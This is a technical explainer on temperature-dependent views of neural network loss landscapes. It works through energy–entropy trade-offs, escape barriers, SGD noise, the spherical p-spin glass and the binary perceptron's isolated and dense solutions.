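# Temperature-dependent views of neural loss landscapes and what they reveal about learned solutions

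## Energy, entropy and temperature in a space of network weights

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the training data. A network with a million weights has a million-dimensional space of possible settings, and the loss gives every point in that space a height. Researchers call the resulting surface the loss landscape.

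Physicists had already encountered surfaces like this in spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose internal forces conflict, so that the energy has a great many separate low points. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) traces how the methods developed for these materials since the 1970s passed into optimisation and then into the study of neural networks. These methods are used to determine which of the low points the system occupies at a given temperature.

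Developers routinely fine-tune trained networks, which means training them further on new data. Fine-tuning erases some of what a network learned earlier, so it would be useful to know in advance which behaviours will last.

Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the loss to energy, the weights to microscopic variables, and the randomness of training to heat. They warn that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, because it depends on the data. This seriously limits the analogy for fine-tuning, which replaces the data.

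### Basins and the Gibbs distribution

A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. Around it, a step of length x along a direction of curvature h raises the loss by ½hx². A basin is the region around a minimum that a noisy process rarely leaves. Basins and behaviours do not match one to one. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, moves the weights to a distant point without changing the function the network computes.

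Now suppose that the weights drift downhill but also receive small random kicks, equally strong in every direction and at every point. They never come to rest. After a long time the probability of finding them at a setting w follows the Gibbs distribution,

p(w) = exp(−βL(w)) / Z, with β = 1/T.

L is the loss, T is the temperature, and β = 1/T is the inverse temperature. The partition function Z is the total of exp(−βL(w)) over all weight settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A point whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times less probable at T = 0.1 and about 22,000 times less probable at T = 0.01. When the loss is an average over n training examples, the exponent is usually written −nβL(w).

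The formula concerns single points, and a basin contains many. Its total probability depends on how low its points lie and also on how much room there is at low loss. Entropy, S, measures that room; it is, roughly, the logarithm of the volume over which the weights wander. Free energy puts the two considerations together:

F = U − TS,

where U is the average loss inside the basin. A basin's probability is proportional to exp(−F/T), so the basin with the lowest free energy holds the most. At zero temperature only the loss counts. As T rises, room counts for more.

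### Two basins, worked in full

In this example, a ten-dimensional space has two well-separated basins. Basin A has loss 0 at its bottom and curvature 100 in every direction. Basin B has a higher loss at its bottom, 0.2303, but is wider, with curvature 1 in every direction.

At temperature T, the weights spread a typical distance of √(T/h) along a direction of curvature h. They therefore spread ten times as far in B as in A along each direction, which makes the volume over ten directions 10¹⁰ times larger. The entropy difference is the natural logarithm of that factor, 23.03. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, give the general rule that each direction contributes −½ ln h to a minimum's entropy. For the two basins, this rule gives the same difference, ½ × 10 × ln 100 = 23.03.

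The random motion also lifts the average loss above the bottom of each basin, by T/2 per direction whatever the curvature, so this part cancels. What remains is

F(B) − F(A) = 0.2303 − 23.03 T,

which is zero at T = 0.01. Above that temperature B holds more probability, and below it A does.

| Temperature | Odds, B to A |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 to 10,000,000,000 |
| 0.009 | 1 to 13 |
| 0.010 | 1 to 1 |
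| 0.011 | 8 to 1 |
| 0.020 | 100,000 to 1 |

Only the noise level changes between the first row and the last; the landscape stays the same, with its lowest point in A. The changeover is also sharper in larger systems. With a thousand directions and a loss gap a hundred times larger, it would still happen at 0.01, but the odds for B at 0.011 would be about 10⁹¹ to 1. This is why large systems can show abrupt phase transitions where small ones shift gradually.

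The rule is hard to apply to real networks because many of their directions have curvature h at or near zero, and −½ ln h grows without limit as h approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and work around it by dropping the smallest curvatures from the sum. A proper treatment has to measure volume directly.

### Barriers, and how long a state lasts

The Gibbs distribution describes the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. The stable basin is the one with the lowest free energy. A basin with higher free energy is metastable if it still holds the weights for a long time. Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues (2016), in *Jump Markov models and transition state theory*, require the typical time to leave to be much longer than the time the process needs to settle into a steady pattern inside the basin.

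An energetic barrier is a rise in loss between two basins. For uniform noise, and a barrier much higher than the temperature, the average time to cross it is

τ ∝ exp(ΔE/T),

where ΔE is the height of the lowest pass above the starting minimum. Chemists know this as the Arrhenius law. The dependence on temperature is severe, since halving T squares the exponential factor.

Suppose the lowest pass between A and B lies at loss 0.3303, which is 0.1 above the bottom of B. At T = 0.005, basin A is the stable state, favored over B by ten billion to one. But the barrier multiplies the time that weights starting in B take to cross into A by e²⁰, or about 500 million. B therefore looks permanent if training ends before they cross.

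The law also has a prefactor that contains the curvatures. In the Eyring–Kramers formula, the version that Di Gesù and colleagues analyse, the escape rate is proportional to the square root of the product of the curvatures at the minimum, because steeper walls send the weights back toward the pass more often. This raises the rate for A by a factor of 10¹⁰ relative to B, which counteracts the effect of A's higher barrier of 0.3303. At T = 0.01 the two effects balance exactly, so crossings in the two directions are equally frequent. This is necessarily the temperature at which the Gibbs probabilities are equal.

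An entropic barrier slows a system because few paths lead through it, even if crossing it takes no extra energy. *Metastability of diffusion processes in narrow tubes* (Hsu, 2025) studies a particle that moves at random through chambers joined by thin tubes. The problem involves no energy, but the particle stays in one chamber for a long time because it rarely reaches the opening. *Glassy Mean-Field Dynamics of the Backgammon model* (Franz and Ritort, 1995) estimates the time to cross an entropic barrier as τ ~ exp(ΔS), where ΔS is the drop in entropy on the way through. Temperature does not appear directly in this estimate. When there is also an energy barrier of height ΔE, the two factors multiply, giving τ ~ exp(ΔS) × exp(ΔE/T).

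Entropy barriers can slow a system's relaxation even when there are no energy barriers. In one simple model, particles sit in boxes, and the energy falls by one for each box that becomes empty. Moving a particle into an occupied box never raises the energy, so the system can reach its lowest energy without ever going uphill. But as the particles crowd into fewer boxes, each remaining box takes longer to empty, and the energy falls ever more slowly. *Glassy dynamics of kinetically constrained models* explains that at zero temperature, systems held by energy barriers stop completely, while systems held only by entropy barriers continue to relax.

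An entropic barrier in a loss landscape can be a valley that narrows while its floor stays level. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example with loss ½g(y)x², where the curvature g changes with the position y along the floor. Averaging over the fast sideways motion leaves a force toward the wider parts, equivalent to an extra energy of (T/2) ln g(y). (The paper prints T ln g(y), omitting a factor of one half.) The probability of each position depends on this energy divided by T, so the temperature cancels. If the curvature in ten sideways directions rises from 1 at the ends of a level floor to 100 at its midpoint, the weights are 10¹⁰ times less likely to be near the midpoint than near the same length of floor at the ends, at any temperature. Cooling slows the random motion, so passage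 takes longer, but the barrier does not grow relative to T.

Temperature can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of barrier. If ln τ rises linearly with 1/T, the main obstacle is loss; if τ changes only as fast as the general pace of motion, the main obstacle is narrowness. Measured cases are often mixed or hard to interpret. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) timed escapes in a small network and inferred a barrier of 0.15, while the barrier along the lowest path was 0.003. They attribute the gap to entropy and curvature.

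### Three quantities called temperature

Papers in this field use one word for three different things. (None of them is the "temperature" that varies a chatbot's wording, which acts on the choice of output words and leaves the weights alone.)

Temperature can be a setting that a researcher picks by hand to draw weights from the Gibbs distribution. Simulated annealing, an early optimisation method, accepts or rejects random changes according to exp(−βE) and gradually lowers T, which Zecchina and Perrupato call a "fictitious temperature". For networks the usual tool is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each downhill step. The variance of this noise must be 2ηT per step, where η is the step size. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) shows that, in a single quadratic well of curvature h, the average loss then settles at T/(2 − ηh), which approaches the correct Gibbs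 value of T/2 as the steps shrink. If the noise variance is fixed instead, the average loss grows without limit as the steps shrink. At finite step size, even a correct sampler samples at slightly too high a temperature, and the error is larger in steeper basins. At η = 0.001 it is 5 per cent in basin A and negligible in basin B.

**The power on a Bayesian likelihood.** Bayesian statistics multiplies a prior distribution over weights by the likelihood, the probability that a given setting of the weights assigns to the data. If L is the average negative log-likelihood over n examples, the likelihood is exp(−nL), and multiplying it by the prior gives a Gibbs distribution with β = 1. Zhang and colleagues write the ordinary posterior in this form. Raising the likelihood to a power β gives exp(−nβL), so the data count for less when β is below 1 and for more when it is above 1. No physical noise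 is involved, and adding data has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the loss in the two-basin example were an average over examples, and the prior treated both basins alike. At β = 1, a hundred examples would then make the basins equally probable, fifty would favour the wide basin by 100,000 to 1, and two hundred would favour the deep one by ten billion to 1.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates the downhill direction at each step from a small random batch of examples, with an error that varies from batch to batch. Larger steps amplify this noise and larger batches average it out, so the effective temperature is roughly proportional to the learning rate (the step size) divided by the batch size. Huang and Deng note that this rule requires small steps and fails for large batches, and that momentum (which carries part of each step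 into the next) brings in another factor. Nobody sets this temperature directly, so Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, infer it from how the loss and the entropy of the weights change together across training runs.

### Why SGD need not follow the Gibbs distribution

The Gibbs formula assumed kicks of equal strength in every direction and at every point. SGD breaks both conditions.

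In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) made a thermodynamic assumption about the forces involved and proved that the long-run distribution of the weights follows the training loss if and only if the noise in stochastic gradient descent is equal in all directions. Otherwise, the distribution follows a different function, whose low points lie elsewhere. They then measured the noise in small image classifiers and found that it acts in only about 1 per cent of the available dimensions. The weights also tended to circulate in loops, which does not happen in thermal equilibrium.

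The strength of SGD's noise also depends on the position in weight space. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Power-law escape rate of SGD* that, for squared-error losses, the noise near a minimum is approximately proportional to the loss itself, so it is weaker where the loss is lower. The escape time then depends on the ratio of the loss at the pass to the loss at the minimum, raised to a power, rather than on the difference between them. In the two-basin example, the loss at the bottom of A is zero, so the network fits every training example perfectly, every batch gives a zero gradient, and the noise vanishes. SGD that arrives there never leaves, at any learning rate and batch size, although uniform noise at T = 0.02 would put nearly all the probability in B.

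Experiments on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, support the same conclusion. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) compares the final distributions under SGD, direction-dependent Gaussian noise and uniform Gaussian noise. With clean labels, the SGD distribution concentrated entirely on the correct value, while the distributions under both kinds of Gaussian noise remained spread out. With noisy labels, the SGD distribution looked approximately like a Gibbs distribution over the duration of the experiment.

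Even so, SGD still favours wide basins, because its noise is strongest in steep directions and makes narrow basins harder to stay in. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of 1,320 weights to tell aeroplanes from cars, fifty times with SGD and fifty times with noise of matching size but without its correlations. SGD reached minima of higher entropy on average. The network was tiny and the entropy estimate relied on the discarded curvatures mentioned above, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The ratio of learning rate to batch size is best treated as a rough control on temperature, and a formula that requires a true Gibbs distribution needs a sampler rather than SGD.

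### Three ways to disturb a solution

A solution's robustness depends on the kind of disturbance. When random noise keeps perturbing the weights but the loss function stays fixed, robustness depends on free energies and barriers. When a single displacement moves the weights, such as rounding them to save memory, it depends on how much low-loss volume lies at that distance. Changing the loss function changes the landscape. Fine-tuning mainly does this, because it introduces new examples and often a new objective. It also involves some noise and displacement, but the weights move chiefly because the old minimum is no longer a minimum.

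Which of the two basins is more robust depends on the disturbance. Displacing the weights by 0.1 in each of the ten directions raises the loss by 5 in A but by only 0.05 in B, so the wide basin, B, is a hundred times more robust by this test. Suppose instead that a new training term tilts the landscape with a slope of 0.1 in every direction. The minimum shifts by 0.001 per direction in A and by 0.1 in B, which raises the original loss by 0.0005 in A and 0.05 in B. A is now more robust, because the steep walls that make it sensitive to displacement also limit how far the tilt moves its minimum.

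Real fine-tuning need not push equally hard in both basins. A direction may be flat because the network's function does not depend on it, in which case new data may exert no force along it either. The outcome depends on how the slope of the new loss lines up with the curvature of the old one, and the formula that predicts the response to reweighted data needs both. A large enough change can also remove a barrier altogether, after which the weights move downhill and the escape-time law no longer applies.

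Escape times measure resistance to noise, and counts of nearby solutions measure tolerance of displacement. Both are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the loss. Finding out how a changed loss affects a behaviour requires changing the loss, or at least measuring how the solution responds to a small change in it.

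## The p-spin glass: a solvable landscape that changes with temperature

The previous section compared two basins. When a landscape has a vast number of basins, the number at each height also affects how probability is distributed among them. Physicists can count them exactly in the spherical p-spin glass, a model with a random energy, exponentially many minima and two separate transition temperatures. Much of the vocabulary for rough loss landscapes comes from this model.

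### A random energy on a sphere

The model has N variables, called spins, which can take any real values as long as their squares add up to N. A configuration is therefore a point on a sphere in N dimensions. With p = 3, the energy is

H(σ) = −Σ Jᵢⱼₖ σᵢσⱼσₖ,

where the sum runs over every group of three spins. Each coupling Jᵢⱼₖ is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 3/N², which keeps the total energy proportional to N. For other values of p, each product contains p spins.

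The couplings stay fixed while the spins move, which physicists call quenched disorder. The spins correspond to a neural network's weights and the couplings to its training data. The couplings have random signs, so no configuration can satisfy all of them, and a move that lowers one term raises others. In *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, Castellani and Cavagna identify this conflict as the main reason disordered systems have so many metastable states.

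Every spin in the p-spin model interacts with every other, so the model has no spatial structure. In a three-dimensional material, a metastable state eventually decays because a small droplet of the stable state can form somewhere and spread, and the barrier to this does not depend on the size of the sample. Such droplets cannot form in the p-spin model, so its barriers can grow in proportion to N, and its metastable states last forever in the limit of large N.

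### Cooling through two transitions

At high temperature there is a single state, in which the spins wander over the whole sphere. One way to follow their motion is to compare the configuration at time t with the one at the start:

C(t) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ(0)σᵢ(t).

This correlation begins at 1 and falls to 0 as the system moves away from its starting point. Castellani and Cavagna show that, for p = 3, a system in equilibrium must satisfy

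C(1 − C) ≤ 2T²/3

at every stage of the fall. The left side is largest at C = ½, where it equals ¼, so the condition holds throughout only if T is at least √(3/8), or about 0.612. The gap between the two sides also sets the speed of the decay. Just above 0.612 the gap almost closes at C = ½, and the correlation stays near that value for a long time before it drops. Barrat, in *The p-spin spherical spin glass model*, solved the equation numerically at temperatures from 0.7 down to 0.613 and obtained a longer plateau at each step. At the dynamic transition, T_d ≈ 0.612, the plateau becomes infinitely long.

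Below T_d, the probability is divided among exponentially many separate states, and a system that starts in one of them stays there. Yet the free energy per spin, apart from a constant, is −1/(4T) on both sides of T_d, so standard thermodynamic measurements don't detect the change. They do detect a second change at the static transition, which Barrat puts at T_s ≈ 0.586. Below T_s, a comparatively small number of the lowest states hold nearly all the probability.

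Physicists obtained this picture with methods that were not fully rigorous, and mathematicians have since proved parts of it. Shattering is the division into exponentially many states, each with an exponentially small share of the probability. Ben Arous and Jagannath proved in *Shattering Versus Metastability in Spin Glasses* (2021) that it occurs in a range of temperatures just above T_s. *Shattering in Pure Spherical Spin Glasses* (2023) proved a stronger form, in which the separated clusters together hold all but an exponentially small fraction of the probability.

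In *Non-Shattering at and Above the Dynamical Temperature*, Kim (2026) proved that for p = 3, shattering in Ben Arous and Jagannath's sense does not occur at or above T_d. (Temperatures are √2 times larger in Kim's units, so T_d appears there as 0.866.) In this definition, the states are bands on the sphere, each containing the points at some fixed overlap q with a stationary point of the energy. If q is at most 1/√2, at most N + 1 bands can fit on the sphere without intersecting, far fewer than the exponentially many that shattering requires. If q is larger, the bands together hold too little of the probability. These two arguments cover every q for p = 3, but for p of 4 or more they leave a gap that Kim closes only at higher temperatures.

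### Why the deepest states need not dominate

The complexity, Σ, is the logarithm of the number of states divided by the number of spins, N, so a complexity of Σ(E) means there are e^(NΣ(E)) minima at energy E per spin. For p = 3, Castellani and Cavagna's formulas put the minima in a narrow band of energies. The top of the band is the threshold energy, −√(4/3) ≈ −1.155, above which the typical stationary point is a saddle, with some directions leading downhill. The complexity is about 0.0132 at the threshold and falls to zero at the ground-state energy, about −1.172. A separate formula in *Ground state energies of multipartite p-spin models* (2025) gives the same value once its energies are divided by √2, and *The free energy of spherical pure p-spin models* (2021) derives the ground-state energy rigorously.

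Small simulations are poorly suited to studying the effects of exponentially many states, because a complexity of 0.0132 has little effect in small systems. The factor e^(0.0132N) is about 560,000 for a thousand spins but only 1.3 for twenty, the largest size for which *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 3-Spin Spherical Model* (2013) computed every stationary point.

The count enters the Gibbs distribution directly. A state with free energy f per spin has a probability proportional to exp(−Nf/T). If there are exp(NΣ) such states, their combined probability is proportional to

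exp(−N(f − TΣ)/T).

The dominant states are therefore those that minimise f − TΣ. This is the same trade-off between energy and entropy, now applied to whole basins. The free energy f already includes the entropy within each basin, and Σ accounts for the number of basins.

Putting T = 0.6, which lies between the two transitions, into Castellani and Cavagna's formulas gives the following values per spin. (Their printed formula for Σ contains a stray factor of N, left out here.)

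| States | Energy at T = 0 | Σ | f | f − TΣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest | −1.1717 | 0 | −0.41653 | −0.41653 |
| Dominant | −1.1619 | 0.00815 | −0.41178 | −0.41667 |
| Highest | −1.1547 | 0.01324 | −0.40864 | −0.41658 |

With 100,000 spins, one of the deepest states is about e⁷⁹² times more probable than one of the dominant states. But there are about e⁸¹⁴ dominant states, so together they are billions of times more probable than the deepest states. As the temperature falls from 0.61 to 0.59, the energy of the dominant minima falls from −1.156 to −1.169. At T_s it reaches the bottom of the band, where the complexity is zero. Lowering the temperature by less than 5 per cent therefore moves the probability from the highest minima to the lowest.

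A state's share of the probability is also a poor guide to how long a system stays in it. At T = 0.6, each dominant state in this example holds only about e⁻⁸¹⁴ of the total probability, but a system inside one still faces barriers that grow with N. If a noisy training process usually arrives at a certain kind of solution, that may be because there are many of them, and it doesn't show that any one of them is hard to leave.

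### Overlaps between replicas

Replicas are copies of a system that have the same couplings but evolve independently. The overlap between two replicas is the average product of their corresponding spins, q = (1/N) Σ σᵢτᵢ. It is 1 for identical configurations and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The self-overlap of a state is the typical overlap between two replicas in that state, and it is larger when the state occupies a smaller region of the sphere. At zero temperature each state shrinks to a single minimum, so its self-overlap is 1.

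Between T_s and T_d, the distribution of overlaps between pairs of replicas does not reveal that there are separate states. Two independent replicas land in the same state with probability about e^(−NΣ), so nearly every pair has overlap zero, as in the single high-temperature state. A second peak appears only below T_s, at an overlap that starts at about 0.645 for p = 3. Its height grows from zero as the temperature falls further, because a few states now hold enough probability for two replicas to land in the same one. By the same reasoning, dissimilar weights in two independently trained networks do not show whether either network is free to move or stuck.

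Overlaps also appear in the calculation of the free energy, which depends on the average of log Z over the random couplings. This average is hard to compute directly, so in the replica method theorists instead average Zⁿ, the partition function of n replicas, and then let n go to zero. The average of Zⁿ depends on the overlaps between the replicas. The simplest assumption is that every pair has the same overlap, since nothing in the set-up distinguishes one replica from another. Below T_s this symmetric solution fails. The correct solution sorts the replicas into groups, with high overlap within each group and zero overlap between groups. This structure corresponds to separate states that all have the same self-overlap.

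Physicists call this one-step replica symmetry breaking. One step is enough for the p-spin model, but other models need more. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, whose spins are +1 or −1 and interact in pairs, the groups contain smaller groups at infinitely many levels. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the resulting tree of states, in which the two smallest of the three overlaps between any three states are almost always equal.

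### Measuring the landscape from a reference point

Franz and Parisi (1995), in *Recipes for metastable states in Spin Glasses*, studied a quantity that does detect the states between T_s and T_d. They take a reference configuration from equilibrium at a temperature T′, then compute the free energy, at temperature T, of a second system constrained to have a fixed overlap q with the reference. Subtracting the free energy of an unconstrained system gives the Franz–Parisi potential V(q), the increase in free energy from holding the second system at that overlap.

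When the two temperatures are equal and above T_d, the only minimum is at q = 0, so a free system drifts away from the reference. *Recent Applications of Dynamical Mean-Field Methods* (2023) describes how, on cooling, the curve first stops being convex and later develops a second minimum. For p = 3, that minimum begins as a flat point at q = ½ when T reaches T_d. Below T_d the flat point becomes a dip, and a system that starts near the reference remains there in a metastable state, even though the minimum at q = 0 is lower.

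The height of the dip is TΣ, because e^(−NΣ) is the probability that the second system would fall into the reference's state by chance. At T = 0.6 the dip is at an overlap of 0.6 and has a height of about 0.0049 per spin. The height falls to zero at T_s, where a few states dominate and sharing one no longer raises the free energy per spin.

Franz and Parisi argue that the rise from the bottom of the dip to the top of the curve estimates the barrier around the state. In the simplest version of their formula, this rise is about 0.0017 per spin at T = 0.6. By the Arrhenius law, it multiplies the escape time by about 18 for a thousand spins and by about 3 trillion for ten thousand. The estimate assumes that the overlap with the reference captures the main obstacle to leaving the state. The curve also had another, shallower dip that they could not interpret. *Temperature evolution and bifurcations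 of metastable states in mean-field spin glasses* returned to such puzzles with a version of the calculation that allows for replica symmetry breaking.

The method also applies to learning problems. Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016) used it in *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* to show that typical solutions of a simple network with discrete weights are isolated.

### Following a state as the temperature changes

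With the reference temperature T′ held constant, varying T shows what happens to one state when it is heated or cooled. In the p-spin model, the average position of the spins in a state points in a fixed direction on the sphere, which is the direction of a minimum of the energy. Changing the temperature changes only the self-overlap. For p = 3 the self-overlap obeys

√q (1 − q) = yT,

where y is a constant for each minimum, smaller for deeper ones. The left side can never exceed 0.385, its value at q = ⅓. Heating therefore loosens a state until q reaches ⅓, and beyond that point the equation has no solution and the state no longer exists.

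A state that is typical at T = 0.6 has y ≈ 0.516 and disappears at about 0.745. The highest states disappear at 0.667 and the deepest at 0.791. All of these states disappear only above T_d, so they can trap a system at temperatures where they hold a negligible share of the probability. Ben Arous and Jagannath likewise proved that metastable states exist up to a temperature they expect to lie above the whole shattering phase.

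Barrat compared this static picture with the system's dynamics. In a numerical solution for a system that started in equilibrium at temperature 0.605 and then ran at 0.6, the correlation settled at the value calculated for the original state at the new temperature, so the system did not move to the states that dominate at 0.6.

Cooling can also destroy a state if the energy contains more than one kind of term. *Following states in temperature in the spherical s+p-spin glass model* (2012) studied a model with three-spin and four-spin terms. The calculation started from a reference in equilibrium at a temperature of 0.805, close to that model's dynamic transition, and the second minimum vanished when the temperature fell to 0.4794. A solution that is stable at one noise level can therefore become unstable at a lower one.

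### Temperature chaos

In temperature chaos, a small change in temperature reorders the states, so that the lowest states before the change are unrelated to the lowest states after it. The pure p-spin model has no temperature chaos. Every term in its energy contains the same number of spins, so multiplying all the spins by √q multiplies the whole energy by q^(p/2). Heating rescales every state in the same way, and a state that starts lower in free energy than another stays lower as long as both exist. Between T_s and T_d, the probability still moves between parts of this fixed order, because f − TΣ depends on temperature.

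In a mixed model the terms shrink at different rates, so the order of two states can reverse. Franz and Parisi found evidence of this in a model with three-spin and four-spin terms. They were cautious about the details because their method becomes hard to interpret when states cross. They also report that earlier work had fully demonstrated temperature chaos in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. The stable ordering of the pure p-spin model is thus a special result of its uniform energy function.

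### Ageing after a quench

Following a state requires a system that is already in equilibrium. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so the closer comparison is a quench, in which a random configuration is suddenly placed at a temperature below T_d. Barrat plots the correlation between the configuration at a waiting time after the quench and the configuration some time later. At T = 0.5, the correlation first falls to about 0.639, which is the self-overlap of the threshold states at that temperature. It then falls further, but this second stage takes longer when the waiting time is longer. Physicists call this slowdown ageing. One proposed explanation of grokking treats the delay before a network generalizes as a similar slow, glassy relaxation.

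The energy of the quenched system falls toward that of the threshold states. If N is taken to infinity first, it never reaches the lower energy of the states that dominate at equilibrium, however long the run. The quenched system and one prepared in equilibrium can therefore have the same couplings and temperature but permanently different energies.

Nishikawa, Ozawa and colleagues (2022), in *Relaxation dynamics in the energy landscape of glass-forming liquids*, review a related effect in mixed p-spin models. Purely downhill descent from an equilibrium configuration reaches lower energies if the starting temperature was below an onset value. Below a second, lower temperature, the descent also becomes exponentially fast because the system starts close to a minimum.

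Nishikawa and colleagues then looked for the change of speed in models of liquids and found it in one where, as in the p-spin model, spatial structure plays no role. In two, three, four and eight dimensions, they found only a smooth change, as small regions where particles rearrange became rarer at lower starting temperatures. The sharp transition depends on the model being mean-field, so showing that it occurs in another system requires separate evidence.

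### The early spin-glass model of deep networks

The resemblance between the p-spin energy and a deep network comes from multiplying weights along paths. In a network with three layers of weights and no constant offsets, each path from an input to the output passes through three weights. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero otherwise. The output is then a sum over paths, and each path contributes

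input × (1 if every unit on the path is active, otherwise 0) × weight × weight × weight.

This is a sum of products of three variables, like the p-spin energy with p = 3. The early model treated the coefficients of the weights as independent random couplings and placed the weights on a sphere. The p-spin results then suggested that poor local minima are exponentially rare in large networks and most high-loss stationary points are saddles.

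Real networks do not meet the independence condition. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths to a single output, but for any one training example, 100 input values and 200 on-or-off states determine all million couplings. The on-or-off states also depend on the weights, so the couplings change as the weights do and the disorder is not quenched. Huang and Deng write that the model's assumptions of independence and redundancy remain unverified for practical architectures.

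Anna Choromanska and colleagues, who proposed the model in 2015, accepted that real networks contain strong dependencies, and responded with an experiment. They trained networks of different sizes on small images of handwritten digits, and the final losses fell into a band that narrowed as the networks grew, as they expected from the spin-glass model. This supports the practical conclusion that large networks rarely end at a very poor minimum. But it is weak evidence for the underlying geometry, because a narrow band of final losses is equally possible in a landscape without separate valleys.

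Other results count against applying the p-spin geometry to neural networks. The p-spin model has isolated minima, separated by barriers that grow with its size. But Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units, the set of weights below any given loss is connected. The best solutions of such networks therefore all lie in one continuous region, with no unavoidable energetic barriers between them, though there may still be entropic ones.

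The pure p-spin model may also be a poor guide to temperature chaos in neural networks. Doubling every weight in the three-layer network multiplies its output by eight, so the output has the uniform scaling that prevents temperature chaos in the pure model. The loss lacks this scaling because squaring the difference between the output and a target gives one term with six weight factors, one with three and one with none, which is closer to a mixed model. The p-spin results therefore do not guarantee that solutions keep the same free-energy ranking at every temperature, and a ranking made at one noise level needs checking at others.

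## The binary perceptron: isolated solutions and dense clusters

The p-spin model replaces training data with random couplings, so its relevance to learning is uncertain. The binary perceptron is a real neural network, though a tiny one, and its energy is the number of errors it makes on a training set. Physicists can still analyse it with the replica method. Practical algorithms almost never find the perceptron's most common type of solution.

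### A neuron that stores random patterns

The binary perceptron is a single artificial neuron with N weights, each of them +1 or −1. It multiplies each of N inputs by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total:

output = sign(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + w_N ξ_N).

The training set has αN patterns, where the load α is the number of patterns per weight. In the storage version of the problem, the patterns and their labels (+1 or −1) are random, so the neuron can only memorise them. A solution is a setting of the weights that gives every pattern its correct label. At zero temperature, the Gibbs distribution gives all solutions the same probability.

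Each random pattern rules out half of the 2^N weight settings on average, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N(1−α)). A typical training set runs out of solutions before the load α reaches 1, where this average falls to one, because a few unusual training sets with a great many solutions inflate the average. In 1989, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to calculate the load at which this happens, called the capacity. Zecchina and Perrupato give it as about 0.833. In large networks, a random training set almost certainly has a solution below the capacity and none above it.

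In a second version, another binary perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels, so the teacher's weights are always a solution. Exponentially many other solutions exist up to a load of about 1.25, and none beyond it.

### Why learning looked hard

With 2,001 weights and a load of 0.5, the neuron has to store about 1,000 patterns. The average number of solutions is around 10³⁰¹, out of 10⁶⁰² possible settings. But a typical solution is isolated. Reaching the nearest other solution requires flipping a fixed fraction of the weights, however large the network is.

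Zecchina and Perrupato compare this landscape to a golf course, where nothing on the surrounding ground shows how close the hole is. The landscape also has exponentially many local minima with a few errors left, which trap simple Monte Carlo searches. A problem has the overlap-gap property when any two solutions are either nearly identical or far apart, and theorists have linked this property to the failure of a broad class of algorithms. An algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should therefore do badly here.

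Yet several simple algorithms do well. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021) reports that focusing belief propagation, an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth between weights and patterns, found solutions to ten random problems with 2,001 weights at a load of 0.5. This success would be very hard to explain if the isolated solutions were the only ones.

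The contradiction could have been an artefact of the replica method, which is not fully rigorous. For the ordinary perceptron, Jian Ding and Nike Sun's 2019 proof supports the value of 0.833 as a lower bound on the capacity. Mathematicians have proved more about a symmetric variant, in which each pattern requires

|w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + w_N ξ_N| ≤ κ√N.

The total must stay inside a band of half-width κ√N, and a narrower band makes the problem harder. If p is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ, the average number of solutions is 2^N p^(αN). In this variant the average also describes typical training sets, so the capacity follows directly from setting the number to one:

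α = ln 2 / (−ln p).

For κ = 1, p is 0.683 and the capacity is 1.82. Baldassi and colleagues cite two 2021 proofs that typical solutions of the symmetric variant are isolated, one by Will Perkins and Changji Xu and the other by Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly.

Abbe, Li and Sly later proved that, at low loads, both variants also have a rare connected cluster of solutions that spans almost the whole space, and that an efficient algorithm can find it. The more detailed results below, including the loads at which clusters break up, still rely on replica calculations and simulations.

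### Counting solutions by their neighbours

The ordinary count gives an isolated solution and a solution with a trillion neighbours the same weight. To find the second kind, physicists change the weighting. For a solution w̃, let 𝒩(w̃, d) be the number of other solutions that differ from it in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy of w̃ at distance d is the logarithm of this number divided by N. The reweighted measure then gives each solution a probability

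P(w̃) ∝ 𝒩(w̃, d)^y.

At y = 0 this is the ordinary count of solutions, and a larger y favours solutions with more neighbours. Here y acts as an inverse temperature, with local entropy in place of negative energy. When y is a whole number, 𝒩^y counts the ways to place y more copies of the network on solutions at distance d from w̃. This suggests a practical search method, in which several copies of a network search for solutions while staying close to a common centre.

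Suppose ten trillion ordinary solutions have 7 neighbours each at some distance, while 150 unusual ones have 22,000 each. At y = 1, the ordinary solutions have nearly all the weight. At y = 3 they have about twice as much as the unusual ones, but at y = 4 the unusual ones have about 1,500 times as much as the ordinary ones. Only the weighting changes with y, and an analysis at y = 0 would not have detected the 150 unusual solutions.

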